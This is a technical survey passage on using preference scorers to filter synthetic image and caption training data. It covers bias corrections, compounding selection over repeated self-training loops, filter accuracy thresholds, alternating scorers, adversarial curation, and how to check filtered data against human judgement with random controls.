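Mannering and colleagues also corrected scores after training. A separate model predicts the attractiveness *A* of the face, and the adjusted score is

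$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1,$$

where *S* is the original score. They chose the two constants to make the adjusted score carry as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the original. For each combination of generator and scorer, they set the constants on 1,000 images and tested them on another 9,000. Across the 20 combinations, the highest correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.35 to 0.11.

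This correction takes little compute and barely changes the scores. With an original correlation of 0.33, even removing the linear relationship completely would leave the adjusted scores correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. But the team did not test how well the adjusted scores predict human preferences. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because a successful correction should lower the scores' agreement with people who chose an image for its pretty face. Comparisons in which one image has a clear fault, such as a deformed hand, would be more informative.

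The correction also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which matched the labels on real photographs 81% of the time. Those labels reflect the taste of particular annotators, and any bias in them carries over into the adjusted scores. The correction may not remove a preference for youth or for one race if that preference is separate from predicted attractiveness.

Cai and colleagues tried to offset the video generator's bias with a scorer biased the other way. They trained it on 2.94 million pairs of images showing the same activity and ethnic group, always marking the woman's image as better, along with about 538,000 other pairs from HPDv2. Training the generator with this scorer reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%. A scorer trained on the reverse labels raised that share to 98%.

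The team deliberately trained a biased scorer to offset the generator's existing bias towards men. Such a scorer can overcorrect when the generator changes, and if used as a filter it would reject good images of men because they show men. The experiment's main results measure gender balance but not image quality, so any loss of quality is unknown.

Filtering allows a simpler approach that neither team tested. The developer can specify race, gender and age in the prompts, generate several images for each combination, and keep the highest-scoring images in each group. Differences in average score between groups then don't affect who appears in the training set. If some combinations yield poorer images, the developer can generate more candidates for them. The scorer can still favour the most attractive faces within each group, so this method works best with a correction for attractiveness.

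## Filtering over several generations of models

A developer can repeat this procedure by training a new model on the examples the scorer selected, then using that model to generate examples for the next round. Even if each round of selection narrows the data only slightly, ten rounds can narrow it severely. A similar loop already exists on the web, though nobody planned it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge.

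Nobody appears to have tested such a loop on a full-scale vision-language model. The evidence comes from proofs about idealised models and from experiments with small image generators and text models. The largest of the text models, Llama-2-7B, went through only one round.

### How selection compounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which the current model produces *K* candidates and a person or scorer picks one. The chance of picking a candidate with score *r* is proportional to *e<sup>r</sup>*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two candidates to *K*. The next model learns to reproduce the picks exactly. If *K* is very large, the update is

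$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]},$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the probability that the model of round *t* produces the output *x*. The update multiplies each probability by the exponential of the score, then divides by the average so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

Suppose half of a model's captions are plain and half are flowery, and the flowery ones score 0.405 higher. People would prefer the flowery caption in only 60% of comparisons, but each round multiplies the odds of a flowery caption by *e*<sup>0.405</sup>, or 1.5. Flowery captions make up 60% of the total after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Their share grows more slowly when *K* is smaller, reaching 55% after the first round with two candidates.

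A hard cut-off can work much faster. If each model exactly reproduced the top 10% of its predecessor's output, three rounds would leave the top 0.1% of the original output. Real models reproduce their training data imperfectly, which adds back some variation and introduces new errors.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e<sup>r</sup>* rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model's outputs therefore keep changing until all those that remain have the same score, the highest that the first model could reach. The remaining outputs can vary only if several tie for that score. In the example, different flowery captions that tied for the highest score would all remain, in their original proportions.

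They also show that, with many candidates, *t* rounds of this loop give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for moving away from the first model. Ten rounds of ordinary training on selected data are therefore equivalent to using one tenth of the penalty that matches a single round. Filtering is milder than reinforcement learning only when there are few rounds.

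The team tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used a score to select 2,500. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised, the classes still became steadily less balanced. The second result is more relevant to preference scorers because nobody had intended to favour any class.

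With best-of-*n* selection on a fixed set of images and questions, repeated filtering and training narrows only how the model answers. Whole subjects can disappear from the training data if the model also generates the images or questions, or if a single score cut-off applies to the entire pool.

### Adding reference data in every round

A developer can counteract the narrowing by mixing a fixed share of reference data, such as human-written captions, into every round. Suppose 30% of each round's captions come from a reference set that is half plain and half flowery. If *p* is the share of flowery captions, the next round's share is

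$$0.15 + 0.7\,\frac{1.5\,p}{1 + 0.5\,p}.$$

With reference data in the training mix, the share of one kind of caption settles near 69% instead of approaching 100%. With only 10% reference data, it settles near 87%. The model still produces a larger share of these captions than the reference set contains.

Ferbach and colleagues prove both of these results for the general case. The average of *e<sup>r</sup>* stays above its value in the reference data, and the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if selected data make up less than 1/*K* of each round. With four candidates (*K* = 4) and 20% selected data, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference data never exceeds 1.39, the same divergence that results from keeping the top quarter of a pool once. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the caption example settles with 70% selected data. In the CIFAR-10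 experiment, a mixture with one third selected data kept the ten classes roughly even, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

Fresh data also help without a scorer. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained OPT-125m, a small text model, for ten generations. When each generation trained only on its predecessor's output, the final training text contained 59% as many rare words as the initial text. With 10% fresh human text in every generation, the figure was 69%, and with 30% it was 81%.

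Le also compared two starting points for each new generation, the original pretrained weights and the previous generation's weights. On research abstracts written after the model's pretraining, continuing from the previous weights made the model worse at predicting rare words. On 2,000 invented facts, with 30% fresh data, models that continued from the previous weights got 65% of the facts right, compared with 19% for models that started from the pretrained weights. But when many facts changed between generations, the models that continued gave outdated answers more often. A developer who continues from earlier weights should check whether the model still gives outdated answers, as well as whether it has learned the new facts.

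### How good the filter has to be

Without a filter, a model passes its mistakes on to its successor. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate a filter must be to prevent this in a single round. They consider questions with two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability *p*, and the filter keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The threshold is

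$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below *p*<sub>⋆</sub> and always wrong if *p* is above it. At *p*<sub>⋆</sub>, the filtered data contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), and the filter keeps 90% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Then *p*<sub>⋆</sub> is 0.67 and 57% of the kept answers are correct, so training succeeds. Without a filter, *p*<sub>⋆</sub> is 0.5 and training fails.

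The change is more gradual in practice. Feng and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, and it was right 20% of the time. Its 50 most likely answers included a correct one 60% of the time, but choosing the one it ranked most likely did not improve accuracy. A new network trained on 10 million of these answers without filtering did worse than the first network, while keeping only correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

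The new network matched the generator at a *p*<sub>⋆</sub> of about 0.65, where the filter kept every correct answer and slightly more than half of the wrong ones. The paper describes this value as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator was 20% accurate, so its error rate was 80%. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for tasks with many possible wrong answers.

In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote summaries of news articles, and three filters chose among them. The best filter compared each summary with one written by a person. Training on the summaries most predictable to Llama-2 itself also produced a better model than the original. Choosing those most predictable to Llama-3 was about as good as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better filter, and a scorer's benchmark rank may similarly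 not predict how well it selects.

Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-2's own filter could choose from many more articles than the original training set contained, so the new articles added information. The filter's success therefore doesn't show that a model can improve without outside information.

### Short-term gains and the long-term limit

A filter that helps in the first round can do harm later. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with linear regression, in which a model estimates the numbers that link inputs to outputs. The filter has its own, slightly wrong estimate of these numbers and accepts only data that roughly agree with it. In one round, filtering removes some random error but pulls the model towards the filter's estimate. The model improves if the filter is accurate enough and accepts enough data.

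Yi and colleagues prove that over many rounds the model converges to the filter's estimate, as long as the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the result.

Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 10.5 and the first model's estimate is 8. If each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the filter's, the successive models' estimates are 8, 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. The error falls from 2 to about 0.13 after two rounds, then grows towards 0.5. The final model is still better than the first because the filter's estimate was closer to the true value. If the first model's error had been 0.3, repeating the loop indefinitely would have made the model worse.

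The team also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The filter was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. Its training set included up to 60,000 real images, so it could pass on information the generator lacked. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. The best generator reached an FID of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Weaker filters stopped helping early or made the images worse.

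Yi and colleagues selected the best 10% separately for each digit so that digits that were easy to generate would not dominate. In a test on news summaries, a small text model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. The filter in that test compared summaries with human-written ones, so the test provides little evidence about biased scorers.

### Filters with a partial view of the real data

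Some filters compare generated images with a set of real ones, but the real set may cover only part of what the model should learn. A hospital, for instance, may have scans only of its own patients. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) examined training loops that keep all earlier data, including the original real data, and add new examples in every round, in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Such a loop remains stable without selection, but they prove that if each round adds only the examples closest to a fixed target, the average of the data moves to that target and the variety shrinks towards zero, roughly as a power of the number of rounds.

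Qiao's loop uses real data differently from Ferbach's, which may explain the apparent conflict with Ferbach's result that real data prevent collapse. Ferbach and colleagues add the same share of real data in every round, while the original data in Qiao's loop shrink to one eleventh of the pool after ten rounds.

Qiao and colleagues divided the real images unevenly among ten data holders and ran the loop for ten rounds, keeping a quarter of the generated images each round. Here the growing pool did not include the original training images. The table shows the final FID on CIFAR-10, on the similar collection STL-10 and on the face collection CelebA.

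| Images selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average of the partial reference set | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of the partial reference set | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Using a shared reference, first version | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| Using a shared reference, second version | 85 | 69 | 75 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both filters with a partial reference set did worse than random selection. On faces they did slightly better, so filtering with a partial reference set isn't always harmful. The best results came from methods that let the ten holders build a common reference without sharing their images. None of these filters used human preferences, but a preference scorer trained on comparisons from a narrow range of images could have the same problem.

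Le found a similar effect with text. Keeping the half of the samples to which OPT-125m assigned the highest probability reduced rare-word coverage to 5% after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. In a simpler model that only counts word sequences, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them but also kept the errors around them. The model became worse at predicting human text than without a filter. Le discussed filters based on reward models but did not test any.

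### Alternating between scorers

The loop can preserve several kinds of output if scorers with different preferences each make some of the selections. In the caption example, suppose a second scorer favors plain captions as strongly as the first favors flowery ones, and each makes half of the selections. When flowery captions are very rare, the first scorer multiplies their share by 1.5 and the second divides it by 1.5. These factors average 1.08, so flowery captions recover. The same holds for plain captions, and the two kinds settle at 50% each. Adding the two scores instead would give both kinds the same total, so the filter would not help a rare kind recover.

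Falahati and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with helpfulness and safety, prove that alternating preserves both kinds of output under these conditions:

- The outputs that each scorer rates near its maximum form separate groups, and the first model already produces some of each.
- All other outputs lose share in every round.
- Each scorer rates the other's group well below its own, so that it rarely strengthens the wrong group.

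The proof assumes many candidates per selection. If the first scorer makes a share *q* of the selections, the limiting share *a* of its group lies in the range

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2},$$

where κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly each scorer still supports the other's group. With *q* at one half and both values at 0.1, the share lies between 44% and 56%. With both at 0.4, the range is 17% to 83%, and at 0.5 it excludes nothing. With perfect separation, the share is exactly *q*, so a developer could set the balance by choosing how often to use each scorer.

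The second condition fails if both scorers rate a compromise highly, as they might an answer that is both accurate and well written. Suppose a third kind of caption gets a factor of 1.3 from each scorer. When plain and flowery captions are equally common, the average factor is 1.25, so the third kind's share grows by 4% per round.

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 loop with one to five scorers, each rewarding a single class. The last column of the table converts the paper's entropy figures into the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

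| Scorers | FID | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 5.4 |

Much of the improvement follows from the design, since each additional scorer protects another class. Even with five scorers, the variety was only about half that of ten equally common classes. The balance between scorers also mattered. When one of two scorers made only 30% of the selections, the output had almost no more variety than a single class. In theory, the smaller group's share should be near 30% if the groups are well separated, so either they weren't or training a real model on limited data lost the smaller group.

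### Changing preferences and malicious selections

The results so far assume that people's preferences stay fixed, but people may come to like what they often see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this by moving preferences slightly towards the average output of the new model after each round. They prove that when all the training data are synthetic, any kind of output can become the only kind the model produces if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and people's preferences.

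In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. This is weak evidence about changing preferences, because a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have had much the same effect. Preferences moved by only 1% per round, and varying that rate did not change the overall pattern.

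When 90% of each round's data were real images, the classes stayed close to even whichever preference came first. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always lead to a single outcome, but for their proof to apply with this experiment's settings, synthetic data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of the total.

They also show that the choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. They aimed to keep each of four classes above 8% of the output, in a setting where images of those classes were expensive to collect. An even mix of reference images achieved this when it made up 80% of the data, while a mix designed to protect the four classes did so at 33%, for about two thirds of the cost.

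In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to make bad selections on a competitor's platform. They prove that the loop still improves the output for honest users if the malicious and honest scores are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the improvement may stop or reverse. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an attack that chose which 20% of the preference labels to flip made the generator produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Flipping labels at random did less damage.

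A malicious group acts like a second scorer in the loop, so it can preserve unwanted output in the same way that alternating between scorers preserves variety. Suppose honest people make 80% of the selections and favour flowery captions by a factor of 1.5, while malicious people make 20% and favour plain ones by a factor of 4. The plain captions then settle at one third of the output instead of disappearing.

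In Wei and Zhang's experiments, adding real data moved the generator back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but not towards what users preferred. Removing unusual selections might catch some attacks, but they warn that it could also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

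## Checking filtered data against human judgement

A developer who filters data to bring a model closer to human judgement needs to know whether people agree with the scorer's choices, whether they prefer the model trained on those choices, and whether the filter caused that preference. Each question needs its own check, because people may agree with the choices and still see no change in the trained model if the discarded examples did little harm. They may also prefer the trained model for a reason unrelated to the scorer, such as rewritten answers. Benchmarks can't replace these checks, since a scorer's benchmark rank may not predict how well it picks the best of several candidates.

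### Agreement with the filter's choices

A recent text filter shows how to measure a filter's agreement with people. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) creates test cases for models that grade AI agents, such as a customer-service agent that rebooks flights. An agent handled the same task twice with different instructions, for example to be warm in one conversation and curt in the other. The instructions determine which conversation should be better, so each pair gets a label without human work. But agents don't always follow their instructions, so some labels are wrong. Two judge models therefore compared the conversations in turn, and the team dropped a pair if either judge disagreed with its label.

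Six people then checked 150 unfiltered pairs without seeing the instructions. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human verdict.

| Pairs | Number | Labels that match the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 73.3% |
| Kept by both judges | 104 | 84.6% |
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 80.0% |

The 95% intervals for the first two rows overlap (66–80% and 76–90%), but the kept pairs are part of the full set, so comparing them with the rejected pairs is more informative. Of the 46 rejected labels, 22 (48%) were correct. This is 37 points below the rate for the kept pairs, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so the filter clearly separated better labels from worse ones. It removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 22 of the 110 correct ones.

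Nearly all the improvement came from the first judge. The second raised agreement only from 84.2% to 84.6%, and eight of the ten pairs it rejected had correct labels. A developer who looked only at the kept pairs would see a slight improvement and miss that the second judge was mostly discarding good data.

The filter doesn't seem to have raised agreement by keeping only easy cases, because the annotators' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.49 for all pairs and 1.51 for the kept ones. Agreement rose more for clarity, from 62% to 81%, than for friendliness, from 90% to 93%, but the filter kept only 26 of the 50 clarity pairs.

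Two people judging the same pair agreed only 67.6% of the time on average. The labels could match the majority more often than that because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. The same filter would probably have appeared less accurate with a single annotator per pair.

All six annotators worked at the same company as Chang and colleagues. The filter checks existing labels, whereas a preference scorer chooses the highest-scoring examples, and the conversations contain no images. The experiment shows that filtering can raise agreement with people, but not how much it would do so for image captions or answers.

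The team also had 25 models score the conversations one at a time, as a preference scorer would, on 1,000 pairs that had passed the filter. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the higher score to the conversation labelled as better, so ties counted as errors. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3-4B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5, and ties explained much of the gap. Qwen3-4B gave both conversations the same score in 57% of pairs but was right on about 85% of the rest. Claude Opus 5 tied on 4% and was right on about 89% of the rest. The pairs that Qwen3-4B could separate were probably easier, but a developer who finds low agreement should still count the ties, because a finer scoring scale may help.

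On average, the 25 models correctly ranked 73% of pairs in which one conversation was meant to be bad and the other acceptable, compared with 63% of pairs in which one was meant to be acceptable and the other good. If preference scorers behave similarly, they are better at removing bad examples than at finding the best of the acceptable ones, which favours mild filtering.

### When a model replaces the human judge

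Model judges are much cheaper than people, so many papers use them to check a scorer's choices. In *Synth-Align*, the later version of their paper, Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024) gave GPT-4o a caption and two images, one chosen by ImageReward and one by CLIP. In 100 comparisons, GPT-4o picked ImageReward's image 53 times and CLIP's 37 times, with 10 ties.

ImageReward won 58.9% of the 90 decided cases. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. If the two scorers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of this size, the team would have needed about 250 decided cases.

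The scorers differ less in practice than 58.9% suggests, because they chose the same image out of four for 36.8% of prompts. Only 10 of the 100 comparisons were ties, so GPT-4o was probably judging mostly prompts on which the scorers disagreed. If so, out of every 100 prompts, the scorers would choose the same image for about 37, GPT-4o would prefer ImageReward's choice for 33 and CLIP's for 23, and the rest would be ties.

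It is also uncertain how well GPT-4o's ratings represent human judgement. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images overall and on six separate qualities. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with theirs at 0.46, compared with 0.40 for ImageReward and 0.50 for PickScore. By this measure, GPT-4o is only slightly closer to people than ImageReward, the scorer it was assessing. Only one person rated each pair, so part of the disagreement reflects differences between individuals.

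GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present, with a correlation of 0.50. But this quality was less closely related to people's overall preference than aesthetics or any of the other qualities. Random mistakes by a model judge make a real difference between two scorers look smaller. If the judge shares a bias with one scorer, it can make that scorer look better than it is.

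Absolute scores from a model need particular care. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), GPT-4o and one human annotator rated the quality of synthetic captions for 1,000 images on a scale from 1 to 10. Accurate captions averaged 8.68 from GPT-4o and 8.13 from the annotator. Captions written to be subtly wrong, used as negative examples in training, averaged 7.98 and 7.10. GPT-4o's averages were higher by 0.55 and 0.88 respectively, so subtracting a constant would not turn its scores into human ones. With only one annotator, the gap may partly reflect that person's strictness.

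### Whether people prefer the trained model

In the Align²LLaVA project, Huang and colleagues used human judges to compare two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one trained on 14,000 scorer-filtered and rewritten examples and the other on the full synthetic dataset. They had GPT-4 write questions about 50 images from MSCOCO and 50 from Flickr30K, then revised the questions by hand. Seven people independently compared the models' answers and preferred those of the model trained on the 14,000 examples for both sets of images.

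The Flickr30K result is more convincing than the MSCOCO one, because the images in the synthetic training data also came from MSCOCO. The paper shows the outcome in a chart, but its text gives no win rates, margins of error or measure of agreement between the seven people. It also doesn't say whether they were the same seven students who had ranked the scorers' training data. If they were, the test would show that the model's output appeals to the people whose preferences were used to filter its training data, but not that it appeals to people in general.

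One hundred images is also a small sample, however many people judge them. If the filtered model won 60% of the comparisons, the margin of error could be as large as 10 points when each image counts once. Treating the seven verdicts on each image as independent would wrongly reduce the margin to less than 4 points.

The test can't separate the effect of the scorers' choices from the effects of the smaller dataset or the rewriting. The rewriting appears to explain most of the gain on open-ended questions.

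A newer human evaluation has a similar problem. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used UnifiedReward to filter data about Southeast Asia and trained the vision-language model Gemma 3 on the result. They also made a merged model by averaging the weights of the regional model (10%) and the original (90%). People ranked the three models' answers. Higher numbers are better in every column below, and the last column averages three benchmarks about the region.

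| Model | Human ranking, global | Human ranking, Southeast Asia | Benchmarks, Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 | 2.54 | 2.09 | 56.3 |
| Merged model | 2.42 | 2.22 | 63.8 |
| Regional model alone | 1.18 | 2.23 | 42.2 |

People ranked the merged model slightly above the original for Southeast Asia and slightly below it globally. The regional gain appeared in Filipino, Thai, Vietnamese and Malay, but not in Indonesian. People also ranked the regional model alone above the original for the region, even though its benchmark average was 14 points lower. A developer would have missed that preference by relying on benchmarks, and the large global loss by asking people only about the region.

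These rankings don't show the filter's effect either. The original Gemma 3 had none of the extra training, which included translated captions and instructions as well as the regional data, and the team did not report results for a model trained on unfiltered or randomly selected regional data. UnifiedReward had done no better than guessing when the team compared its scores with human ratings of regional images, so the regional data may have helped even if the scorer didn't pick out the better examples.

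### Random controls of equal size

A model trained on filtered data may do better than one trained on the full dataset because of the scorer's choices, the shorter training or a different mix of tasks. A random control separates the effect of the scorer's choices from that of shorter training. The developer draws a random subset of the same size from the same pool, applies any rewriting used on the filtered set, and trains an identical model on it for the same number of steps.

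Without this control, a mediocre filter can look impressive. In *Filter Images First, Generate Instructions Later*, Safaei, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 on 15% of two standard datasets, chosen in several ways. The table gives average benchmark performance as a percentage of that reached by training on the full dataset.

| Selection method | LLaVA-1.5 data | Vision-Flan |
|---|---|---|
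| PreSel, the paper's own method | 97.9 | 100.1 |
| TypiClust, typical images from each cluster | 96.8 | 92.0 |
| Random | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| COINCIDE, coverage of concepts and skills | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Perplexity | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| CLIP score | 90.3 | 92.2 |
| Self-Filter, a learned score | 88.8 | 94.2 |

On the LLaVA-1.5 data, selecting 15% of the examples with CLIP kept 90% of the performance, but random selection kept almost 96%. Without that comparison, the CLIP result could look like a success. On each dataset, random selection beat six of the seven earlier methods tested, two of which the table leaves out. Self-Filter took 73.5 hours of GPU time to choose the examples and 11 to train on them, while training on all the data took 76 hours.

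Safaei and colleagues suggest that many of these methods spread their choices badly across tasks and favour difficult examples over visual variety. One method not in the table chose mostly from a group of tasks that makes up nearly a quarter of the LLaVA-1.5 data, although a few examples of those tasks are enough. PreSel first estimates how much each task matters, then picks typical images from clusters within each task. Changing only the mix of tasks and choosing at random within each one gave 96.2%, half a point above ordinary random selection. Choosing typical images from clusters instead raised the result to 97.9%.

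Developers can use the same idea to make a second control, a random subset with the same mix of tasks as the filtered data. If a model trained on this subset performs as well as one trained on the filtered data, the scorer helped only by changing the mix, which developers can do without a scorer.

None of the methods in the table uses a score trained on human preferences. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a more direct test, although it involves only text. To train a small language model that evaluates other models' answers, the developers filtered four of their largest datasets with ArmoRM, SynthAlign's answer scorer. For each dataset, they compared training on the examples ArmoRM selected with training on an equal number (for example, 20,000) chosen at random. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others, so they used the results to set a threshold for each dataset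 and decide whether to include it.

A developer should retest a scorer before applying it to a new dataset, even if it worked on an earlier one. Testing several thresholds and keeping the best one makes the filter look better than it is, because part of its advantage will be due to chance. The final comparison should use test questions that were not used to choose the threshold.

Training the same model twice can give different scores, so one run on filtered data and one on a random subset are rarely enough for a comparison. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the two runs has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. With three runs of each, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. Each random run should use a newly drawn subset, because one subset may be unusually good or bad.

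### An order for the checks

The first three checks can expose a bad filter without the compute of a training run. The developer should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results.

1. Inspect the rejected examples. Mix 200 of them with 200 kept ones, hide the scores, and have two people mark each example as fit or unfit for training. Stop using the filter if the kept examples are not clearly better. With 200 of each, a difference of less than about 10 points could be chance. For best-of-*n* selection, people should instead compare the chosen answer with a random candidate for the same question.

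2. Compare aspects before and after filtering. Measure answer length, the mix of subjects, hallucinations and safety in both the pool and the kept set, along with the range of people shown if the scorer selects images. A change in length or subjects may be repairable by selecting within groups. Stop if hallucinations or unsafe answers have become more common, or if a group of people or a subject the model needs has nearly disappeared and selecting within groups doesn't restore it.

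3. Remove the image and rescore. Collect a few hundred pairs in which people agree that one answer fits the image and the other doesn't, and count how often the scorer prefers the right one. Then repeat the test with a blank image. Stop if accuracy hardly falls, because the scorer is then judging the wording. For a scorer that selects generated images, swap the prompts instead and stop if the ranking of the images hardly changes.

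4. Train a random control. Use the same number of examples and training steps, and repeat both kinds of run at least three times. Add a control with the same mix of tasks if the filter has changed the mix. Stop if the filtered model's lead over the ordinary random control is no larger than the variation between runs. If the control with the matching mix does equally well, keep the mix and drop the scorer.

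5. Evaluate with a different scorer. Have the filtered model and the random control answer new questions, then score the answers with a model that has a different base and learned from different comparisons. Stop if the filtered model leads only according to the original scorer, since it has probably learned that scorer's quirks. A lead on both scorers is encouraging but not conclusive, because both may overrate long answers.

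6. Ask people to compare the filtered model with the random control. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes a design worth copying. Three annotators judged the same 400 pairs of images, 200 for each of two comparisons between models. They could declare a tie, and the order of the images and the names of the models were hidden from them. The analysis averaged the three verdicts on each prompt before calculating a margin of error, so it did not treat them as independent. When two annotators both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time. For filtered data, people should say which answer they prefer and, separately, which is more accurate. With 400 questions for a single comparison, the margin of error is at most about 5 points. Stop if people show no clear preference for the filtered model, or if they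 prefer its answers but find them less accurate.
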